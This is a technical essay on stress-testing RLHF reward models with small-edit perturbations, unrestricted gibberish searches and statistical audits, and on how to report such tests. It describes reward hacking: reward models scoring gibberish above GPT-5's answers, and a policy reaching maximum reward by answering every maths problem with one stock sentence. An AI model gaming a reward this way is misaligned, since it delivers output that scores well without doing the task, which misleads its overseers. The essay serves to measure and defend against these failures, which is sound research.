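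Even a correct class label may not determine how responses should rank. If "preferred" means harmless, a rambling but harmless variant keeps its class, although people might like it less than a clear answer with a minor fault. The policy may also be a language model steered by the reward model being tested, so the reward model's scores help determine which of them count as wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang did not collect new human labels for the variants they trained on because of the cost, but suggest that human annotation could make the data more reliable.

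### Correcting for a judge's errors

If people label a sample of the judge's verdicts, a tester can estimate its error rates and correct the attack success rate. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real quality drops that the judge reports. Specificity, q₀, is the share of pairs without a drop for which it correctly reports none. If θ is the true share of drops and p the share that the judge reports, then

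p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), so θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The first term counts real drops that the judge catches, and the second counts false alarms. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

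Suppose 700 attacks raise the reward score, and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 reports a quality drop in 40% of them. The corrected rate is

(0.40 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 0.29

Quality really fell in 200 of the 700 cases, and the judge detected 180 of them. It also wrongly flagged 100 of the other 500, for a total of 280 apparent successes, or 40%. More than a third of these were errors. With these error rates, the measured success rate is too high when the true rate is below two-thirds and too low when it is above. Even an attack that never lowered quality would appear to succeed 20% of the time.

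The correction should cover only attacks that raised the score, because a judge error can't make any other attack count as a success. If the score rose in 60% of all attacks and the judge reported a drop in 40% of those, the raw success rate is 24%. Correcting the 40% first gives 28.6%, so the corrected success rate is 0.60 × 0.286 ≈ 17%. Applying the formula directly to the 24% gives about 6%, which is far too low.

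The same reasoning limits the possible error rates of the judges in the TextFooler comparison, if we take people's verdicts as correct and ignore sampling error. People confirmed 19.61% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56%, and Llama 405B confirmed 2%. Even if DeepSeek-R1 caught every drop that people saw, it must also have reported one in at least 45% of the cases where they saw none. Llama 405B caught at most about a tenth of the drops that people saw. No single pair of error rates could therefore correct both judges' results. For example, a specificity of 0.8 can't be right for Llama 405B, because it would turn the 2% into a negative rate.

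The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of judged attacks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled examples without and with a real drop. With 300 attacks and 100 examples of each kind, the 95% interval around 29% runs from about 17% to 40%. Judging more attacks narrows it only to about 20–37%, because uncertainty about the judge's error rates remains. In this example, labelling more examples without a drop would narrow the interval most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows as 1/J², where J = q₀ + q₁ − 1. If J fell from 0.7 to 0.2, the interval would be at least three times as wide.

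It may be better to have people label the attacks themselves. If people judged 200 of the attacks directly, the interval would be about 22–35%, narrower than the corrected interval even with unlimited use of the automatic judge. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, and found that none would give a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly. On an easier benchmark, one judge did.

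The correction works best when the judge is accurate. Its error rates must be the same on the labelled sample as on the attacks, though the share of real drops may differ. Error rates on ordinary responses are unlikely to match those on attacks, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmful content often did little better than chance on attacked outputs, and that searches over many candidates picked out the judges' false positives. The labelled examples should therefore come from the same reward model and the same attack, with the same edit limit and search effort.

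## What limited attacks miss: searches and policies that may write anything

A perturbation attack stays near an existing response, but a policy in reinforcement learning writes each response from scratch. RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty is easy to mistake for a loose edit limit.

### A divergence penalty does not limit edits

In the notation of Bukharin and colleagues, slightly simplified, RLHF maximises

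E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence compares the probabilities the two models assign to each output.

Suppose a user asks where to keep milk, and the starting model has only two possible answers, "Keep it in the fridge." and "Keep it on the fridge." Let p be the starting model's probability of giving the second answer and q the policy's. Then

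KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This formula doesn't depend on the wording of the answers. If p is 1% and the policy ends up always giving the second answer, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6, and it would be the same if the second answer were a long, unrelated poem. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the divergence would be only ln 2 ≈ 0.7, though the edit distance between the two fridge answers would still be 1.

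The best policy under this objective multiplies the second answer's starting odds by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is its lead in reward score. With a one-point lead and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. An answer that starts at 1% rises to 99.6%, while one that starts at one in a trillion rises only to about two in a hundred million. The penalty therefore mainly suppresses text that the starting model would almost never write. It does little to stop a fluent mistake, even one many edits away from a good answer. An edit limit, by contrast, allows many typos that no trained chatbot would make and excludes almost every newly written answer.

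The divergence penalty may also be less effective than its formula suggests. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but its gold score there did not measurably improve.

### Unreadable text with top scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed both restrictions. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that didn't have to stay near any response or even write in a human language. It received only scores from the target. Their main target was the Llama-based, 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. They also attacked a Qwen-based model from the same family. Each attack produced eight responses to each of 100 prompts, and a response succeeded if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

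| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Llama-based model: beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Qwen-based model: beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, first version of the attack | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second version of the attack | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's response repeated programming terms among scraps of several languages and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

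The GPT-5 response answers the prompt and the gibberish doesn't, so any reader can confirm without a meaning filter that the ranking is wrong. Near-ties, clumsy synonyms and accidental improvements aren't a problem here.

These reward models gave random tokens low scores, so they don't overrate all strange text, and the attack had to search for strings that work. Before training, the second version averaged −18.2 against the Llama-based model and beat GPT-5 in about 1% of cases. A tester who checked only a handful of random strings would probably have concluded that the model handles nonsense well.

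A limit on length could also have hidden the flaw. Zhang and colleagues truncated the first version's responses and rescored them. Their average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length up to 1,792 tokens. The truncated responses averaged about 7 at 1,792 tokens, while the full 2,048-token responses averaged above 30. The largest addition tested in *Reward Under Attack* was only 100 tokens. However, the attack had optimised these responses at full length, so a search for short gibberish might still find other strings that work.

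This experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF would end in gibberish, because the attack ran without a divergence penalty. The second version led GPT-5 by 26.3 points. By a rough calculation, with β = 0.01 applied to raw scores, the best policy would make the gibberish more likely than an equally long ordinary answer with GPT-5's average score if the starting model's log-probability for the gibberish was less than 2,630 lower. Over 2,048 tokens, that allows a difference of about 1.3 per token. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would have an average log-probability of −11.8 or lower, which is far below that limit, but repeated fragments become much more probable once the model can predict the repetition. The penalty alone might therefore not exclude such text. An ordinary policy would also have to sample something similar before training could reinforce it, which seems unlikely.

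Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a divergence penalty is enough depends on how quickly large reward errors become rare. If very large errors are extremely rare (light-tailed), the best policies can reach arbitrarily high true quality as the penalty is weakened. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high reward with no more true quality than the starting model.

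The two-answer formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model writes one particular output once in a billion responses, and training raises its frequency to 1%. The divergence is only about 0.15. If the reward model overrates that output by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about 10 even though the other 99% of responses are no better than before.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed. The gibberish results don't contradict this, because the tail depends on how often the starting model would produce such an error, and it would hardly ever write these strings.

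### Why test small edits at all

A limited attack can show what changed a score. *Reward Under Attack* trained a small policy against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model, which raised the policy's average score on held-out maths problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the policy's solutions while keeping the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain, so that share apparently came from style. An unrestricted search could have shown that the reward model was exploitable, but not how much of the gain depended on wording.

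The remaining 57% probably didn't reflect better mathematics, since the policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%. Rephrasing may have preserved other features that the reward model overrates, such as the number of steps.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed scores, although that test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. It therefore seems worth repeating small-edit tests on the outputs of a trained policy, where features that the reward model scores too highly should be more common.

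Slightly edited responses also resemble the inputs a reward model receives when nobody optimises hard against it. Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model. With n = 64, text that the starting model writes once in a billion responses would still appear less than once in ten million, so mistakes on ordinary text matter far more. *RewardBench 2* found that accuracy on its unaltered examples strongly predicts how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on the best of 64 responses to each prompt, and their language-model judge preferred the results when the paraphrase-trained reward model had selected the responses.

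A policy can easily exploit some of the errors found with small edits while still writing readable text. *HARVE* (2026), which proposes a way to repair reward models, compares good responses with versions that use known tricks to gain reward. Eight reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. But when the trick was removing hedges, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good response only 21.4% of the time. Deleting a justified "may" changes only a few characters, and a policy could easily learn to leave it out. Flaws like this deserve attention before gibberish does, because a policy is much more likely to find them during ordinary training.

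### Passing is weak evidence

The Qwen process reward model in *Reward Under Attack* looked robust in both the rephrasing test and the search for harmful tokens, though that search was weak. But when a policy trained on its scores, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

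A response with no mathematics has no wrong step for this reward model to detect. Neither limited test could have produced this response, because rephrasing keeps the content of a solution and the token search only adds to it. The response is a single sentence of 47 characters, so turning a 2,000-character solution into it takes at least 1,953 edits. A tester could have found the flaw without any search by scoring a few empty or unfinished answers, which are easy to add to any test.

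The two Skywork models that Zhang and colleagues attacked are a second example. *Reward Auditor* had tested both with ten kinds of change to the prompt or the responses. The Llama-based model's confidence dropped significantly under six of them, and the Qwen-based model's under only two. The Qwen-based model may well be the better choice for users who make typos, but both models scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers more than 90% of the time, and the audit did not reveal that failure.

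### What training runs show

The best evidence on whether robustness helps in RLHF comes from training policies on hardened reward models. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary reward models and on versions hardened at medium and high strength. Each reward model was built on the same Llama model as its policy. Policies trained on hardened models tended to drift less from their starting point, measured by KL divergence per token, and the high-strength versions reduced drift the most.

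Gemini 3 Flash then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The table compares policies trained on hardened reward models with those trained on the ordinary one. The last column gives the average rating from −2 to 2, where positive numbers mean the hardened model's policy was rated higher.

| Hardening | Penalty β | Hardened preferred | Tie | Ordinary preferred | Average rating |
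|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Leaving out ties, the hardened models' policies won about 52% of comparisons at the weaker penalty and 54% at the stronger one. The significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs.

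Training with the ordinary reward model also helped. At β = 0.01, the judge preferred the resulting policy to the original Llama model by 55.5% to 39.2%. Long searches had flipped the smaller ordinary reward model's preferences more than nine times out of ten, so a high attack success rate doesn't seem to mean that training will fail.

The hardened models' advantage is hard to attribute to resistance to small edits. The published attack results cover the 3-billion-parameter reward models, while the judge compared policies trained on the 8-billion-parameter ones. The hardening also combined four kinds of training, and no policy was trained on a reward model hardened with just one of them.

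Medium hardening also raised the larger reward model's average accuracy on two preference benchmarks from 66.9% to 67.8%, which could have improved the policy by itself. But the high-strength version's accuracy was 67.1%, almost the same as the ordinary model's, and its loss on held-out preference data was slightly worse, yet its policy did about as well as the medium one. Tamber and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that robustness helps apart from any gain in accuracy.

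Lower drift may also occur either because a hardened reward model prevents exploitation or because it gives the policy less reason to change. The study normalised every reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses, which removed simple differences of scale, but a hardened model's scores could still rise less steeply for unfamiliar responses. The judge's preference suggests that the policies learned something useful. But the study didn't track an independent measure of quality during training, which would have shown whether and when reward hacking began.

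Bukharin and colleagues tracked quality during training. They describe the time until reward hacking begins as the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness. Policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with conventional reward models. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the best score with Adv-RM was only slightly higher, so most of the benefit was a delay in hacking.

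Adv-RM's results support training on adversarial examples, but not necessarily on small edits. Its examples came from an attacker that could write anything, and no reward model in the comparison trained on limited edits. Some of the benefit may come from training on any unusual rejected text, adversarial or not. A simpler method that trains on responses taken from other prompts was a strong competitor, though its training was less stable. Adv-RM also needed three times as much computation as conventional RLHF (672 GPU-hours against 224).

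No published study seems to measure reward models with limited attacks and then check which ones lead to reward hacking. *Reward Auditor* comes closest. For each of ten reward models, it trained one policy under normal conditions and another with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The more a reward model's confidence had dropped in the audit, the less often the policy trained with alterations won (rank correlation −0.881).

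That correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, partly because the study chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. If every low-risk model had beaten every high-risk one, and the order within each group had been random, the correlation would still have averaged about −0.76. The audit and the training also used the same kinds of alteration and the same chat dataset. Finally, the study compared each policy only with its counterpart from normal training, so a reward model that caused severe hacking in both policies could still have done well.

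A direct test would also have to account for other differences between reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* found that RLHF results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model. Researchers could use the same policy and search effort to attack every reward model, and record when an independent quality score starts to fall.

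Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 30 reward models. Conventional policy training took Bukharin and colleagues about 192 GPU-hours per run, so 30 runs would take roughly 5,800 GPU-hours, not counting the attacks or judging quality.

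## Running and reporting a test: a worked example

In this invented example, a tester wants to know which of two reward models, A and B, is easier to fool with word substitutions. The numbers are chosen so that the models' ranking reverses when the tester changes the edit-distance limit or the meaning-preservation check.

### The design

The tester collects 200 preference pairs that both models rank correctly, each with a 200-word rejected response. The attack edits only the rejected response and succeeds if the edited text outscores the chosen response. A masked language model proposes ten substitutes for each word, and the attack can't change numbers, units or negations.

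The tester limits the attack to 1, 5 or 20 replaced words. A meaning filter compares the 11-word window around each change with the original text and takes the lowest cosine similarity as the score. The tester tries score thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95, both calibrated on edits from this attack.

The search scores up to 2,000 candidates per response at every limit, so a higher success rate at a looser limit can't come from more searching. The 2,000 candidates include every permitted one-word edit but almost none of the 20-word edits.

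Human raters then check a random sample of 40 successes for each combination of model, limit and threshold, or all of them if there are fewer than 40. They see the original and edited rejected responses in random order, with the differences highlighted and no scores or model names. A success is valid if they judge the edited response no better than the original.

| Threshold | Word limit | A: raw successes | A: quality did not rise | A: valid successes | B: raw successes | B: quality did not rise | B: valid successes |
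|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 30 (15%) | 90% | 27 (13.5%) | 12 (6%) | 75% | 9 (4.5%) |
| 0.80 | 5 | 70 (35%) | 90% | 63 (31.5%) | 100 (50%) | 40% | 40 (20%) |
| 0.80 | 20 | 88 (44%) | 75% | 66 (33%) | 170 (85%) | 60% | 102 (51%) |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20 (10%) | 95% | 19 (9.5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 80% | 4 (2%) |
| 0.95 | 5 | 40 (20%) | 95% | 38 (19%) | 30 (15%) | 70% | 21 (10.5%) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 48 (24%) | 87.5% | 42 (21%) | 50 (25%) | 70% | 35 (17.5%) |

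Where there were more than 40 successes, the valid count is an estimate: the raw count multiplied by the share in the sample.

### Why the models change places

With a threshold of 0.80 and a limit of five words, model B looks more brittle on raw successes (50% against 35%), but model A looks more brittle once the raters have checked them (31.5% against 20%). Many rejected responses contain a mistake that a substitution can repair. For example, replacing "daily" with "monthly" makes advice on watering a cactus much better. Model B correctly raises its score for such repairs, which account for most of its flips at this limit. Model A flips mostly because it overrates a few words, such as "certainly".

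When the limit rises to 20 words, A's valid success rate hardly changes, because five substitutions are enough to exploit its short list of overrated words. B has many small errors. Five of them rarely close the gap to the chosen response, but 20 often do, so B becomes the more brittle model.

The stricter threshold removes most of that difference. Twenty changes in 200 words average about ten words apart, so the window around one change usually contains another, and the combined changes fail the filter. B's valid success rate falls from 51% to 17.5%, slightly below A's.

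The valid counts are conservative because they exclude flips where the response was repaired, even though a repaired response may still be worse than the chosen one. If raters also compared those two responses, their judgments would show which of the excluded flips to count.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. B's 102 valid successes are 51% of the 200 responses. If the tester drops the 68 invalid successes from the data instead of counting them as failures, the rate becomes 102/132, or 77%.

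Published validity rates also vary with the type of edit. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer a question with a probability, an option or a level instead of text. Language-model reviewers judged that the correct answer stayed the same after 73% of character edits, 69% of word substitutions and 93% of sentence paraphrases. The reviewers applied stricter rules to every edited input that had fooled a model, because only those could inflate the success rate.

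### How many successes people need to check

Write r for the raw success rate, v for the share of successes that are valid, N for the number of pairs and m for the number of successes the raters check. The valid success rate is rv, and its variance is approximately

v²r(1 − r)/N + r²v(1 − v)/m

The part with N comes from the choice of pairs, and the part with m comes from the human check. For B at 20 words and a threshold of 0.80, the human check contributes 95% of the variance. The table shows the effect of checking more successes, assuming the raters find the same valid shares each time.

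| Successes checked per model | 95% interval for B's valid success rate | 95% interval for B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% to 77% | −11 to 47 points |
| 20 | 33% to 69% | −3 to 39 points |
| 40 | 38% to 64% | 3 to 33 points |
| 80 | 41% to 61% | 6 to 30 points |
| All | 44% to 58% | 8 to 28 points |

With 20 checks per model, the tester couldn't tell which model was more brittle. Doubling the number of pairs to 400 while still checking 40 successes would only narrow B's interval from ±13.2 to ±13.1 points. Checking 80 successes from the original pairs would narrow it to ±9.6.

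These intervals assume that the raters are always right and that the two models' results are independent. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so a paired analysis would often give a narrower interval for the lead. At the 0.95 threshold, A leads by 3.5 points at 20 words, with a margin of ±7.9 points, so the data don't support ranking the models there.

### Success curves and random edits

A single success rate would hide most of this. A tester who used only the one-word limit would report that A is three times as brittle as B, while one who used only the 20-word limit would report that B is more brittle. Plotting valid success against the edit limit shows both results, and shows that A's curve flattens after five words while B's keeps rising. This suggests that training examples containing the overrated words might fix much of A's problem, but that B probably needs broader training.

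Straight lines between the measured points cross at a limit of about 11 words. The test has no data between 5 and 20 words, so also testing limits of 8, 10 and 15 would help locate the crossing.

The tester also needs a baseline for how often the models flip without a search, so the tester makes one random edit of each response, with the same number of changed words, the same substitutes and the same filter. Raters check every resulting flip. The table gives valid success rates at a threshold of 0.80.

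| Words changed | A: random edit | A: search | B: random edit | B: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 31.5% | 1% | 20% |
| 20 | 6% | 33% | 14% | 51% |

Random edits to 20 words flip B on 14% of responses, so ordinary rewording is already a problem for it. Most of A's failures appear only under search. If random edits had flipped B 48% of the time, the search would have added almost nothing, and B's 51% flip rate under search would mainly describe how it handles 20 random changes.

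The baseline matters even more when an attack tries to lower the score of a chosen response. Clumsy substitutions make the response worse, so its score should fall, and without the baseline a tester could attribute that fall to the attack.

Hu and colleagues provide a real comparison, though their attacks include inserted arguments and commands as well as small edits. Resending identical requests changed 0.17% of correct decisions, while the attacks changed 46.3%. On a sample of 465 combinations of question and attack method, the first edit proposed by a language model succeeded 13.1% of the time without further search, nearly a third of the full search's 43.2% success rate.

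### Testing for a shift in confidence

A reward model can lose much of its preference for the better response without a ranking flip. *Reward Auditor* describes a statistical test for such losses. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the score gap in each pair into a confidence M that the chosen response is better, then calculates the confidence M′ after a perturbation. The paired difference is ΔM = M − M′. Here is an invented example with five pairs:

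| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

All five confidences fall but stay above 0.5, so there are no flips. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns, and only the all-positive one gives an average as high as 0.06. The p-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03.

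Larger datasets have too many sign patterns to list, so the permutation test draws B random ones. For each, it computes

t = mean(ΔM) / (sd(ΔM) / √N)

where sd is the standard deviation. If c of the random patterns give a t at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The test doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution, which they often didn't in the study's data.

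With enough pairs, even a trivial drop becomes statistically significant, so the method also includes an effect size, mean(ΔM)/sd(ΔM). In the example, the effect size is 0.06/0.032, or about 1.9. A model counts as unsuitable only if the drop is significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the user chooses.

The effect size measures how consistent the drop is, so reports should also include the average drop to show how large it is. An average drop of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.40 has an effect size of only 0.5, although it is more than three times the drop in the example.

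Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. If the score gap falls from 8 points to 5, confidence drops by less than 0.01, but if it falls from 1 point to 0.5, confidence drops by 0.11. A model with widely spread scores can look steadier than one with compressed scores, even if both rank every pair the same way.

### Ten tests at once

*Reward Auditor* applies ten perturbations to each model. Five change the prompt (e.g. by adding a web link or typos) and five change the responses (e.g. by translating or lengthening them). If no perturbation had any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

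The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. With L tests and a target of α, it finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no higher than αk/L, and reports those k results as findings. With ten tests, a target of 5% and k = 4, the cut-off is 0.02. The version in *Reward Auditor* divides each test's cut-off by an estimated probability that its perturbation has no effect. If that probability is 0.5 for the response perturbations, their cut-off rises to 0.04.

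Under this procedure, whether a drop counts as significant depends on the other nine tests. This is probably why, in the chat results, an effect size of 0.162 is marked significant for a model with several stronger drops, while 0.192 is not for another model.

With ten tests and a 5% target, the paper's upper bound on the expected share of false alarms is at least about 39%, so the mathematical guarantee is weak. The true share may be much lower, but the proof doesn't establish that.

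### What the audit found, and what it didn't check

On chat questions, 22 of the 26 models had a significant drop under at least one perturbation, and 15 had one under both prompt and response perturbations. (The paper's text gives 21 for both, which doesn't match its table.) Translating the responses caused a significant drop in 22 models, more than any other perturbation.

Significant drops were much rarer outside chat and safety. They occurred in 107 of the 260 combinations of model and perturbation for chat, 28 for maths and 16 for code. *Reward Auditor* concludes that reward models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones. However, a model already at chance on code would have no preference for a perturbation to weaken, so interpreting these results requires each model's original accuracy.

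The study also compares its effect sizes with a simpler measure, the change in accuracy. In the policy-training experiment described earlier, accuracy change had a rank correlation of −0.261 with the win rate, compared with −0.881 for audited risk. The comparison is biased towards the audit because the models were chosen for especially low or high audited risk, which exaggerates the correlation for audited risk but not for accuracy change.

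A more basic problem is that the study reports no check that the perturbed texts kept their quality. Its published examples suggest that some didn't. One answer correctly gives Tuesday as the 23rd of a month that begins on a Monday, but the lengthened version gives Wednesday. If that was the chosen response, a reward model's confidence in it should fall.

Another example describes a Danish pork dish as "roast beef". The synonym version removes this mistake, which improves the response. If it was the rejected response, confidence in the chosen one should fall here too, but the audit would count both falls as evidence of a vulnerability. Two examples can't show how often this happened, so the significant synonym results in 20 models are an uncertain measure of brittleness until someone checks a sample of the texts.

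The permutation test is also unsuitable for edits chosen by a search. A search for edits that lower confidence will make nearly every difference positive for almost any model, so a tiny p-value is expected. In the invented evaluation, the tester should apply the test to the random edits, after removing those raters consider invalid.

### What a report must state

Some reporting problems come from how a study defines its measures. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker of language models, treats a lower percentage of changed tokens as a sign of less distortion of meaning. But a small edit can change the meaning substantially, as when 5 mg became 50 mg. The paper's query count also leaves out the queries used to train the attacker. Although those queries used few resources, omitting them prevents readers from comparing the total search effort with that of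 an attack that needs no training.

A success rate also needs a clear denominator, such as responses or prompts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attacks on the Qwen-based reward model, 743 of 800 responses (92.9%) beat GPT-5's answer. At least one of the eight responses per prompt won on 94 of the 100 prompts. The two rates are close because all eight responses failed on six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. If each response had succeeded independently 10% of the time, the expected success rate per prompt would have been 57%.

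| What to state | In the invented test | Sign of a problem in a published result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Replaced words | A small share of changed tokens serves as evidence that the meaning survived, as in *RL-ATTACK* |
| Limit | At most 1, 5 or 20 words in a 200-word response | Only an average edit size, or results at a single limit |
| Filter and threshold | Lowest cosine with the original in any 11-word window, at least 0.80 or 0.95 | An average similarity with no minimum, or a threshold with no named encoder |
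| Search effort | Up to 2,000 candidates per response at every limit | A defence that looks strong only against a small search, as with the retriever that Tamber and colleagues tested |
| Success criterion | The edited rejected response outscores the chosen one, counted per response | A percentage that could refer to responses, prompts or only the valid edits |
| Reference judge | Blind human raters who see the changes highlighted | The tested model also checks the edits, or the tie rate is missing |
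| Validity rate | 40% to 95%, from up to 40 checked successes per setting | No comparison of edited texts with their originals, or printed examples in which the answer changes, as in *Reward Auditor* |
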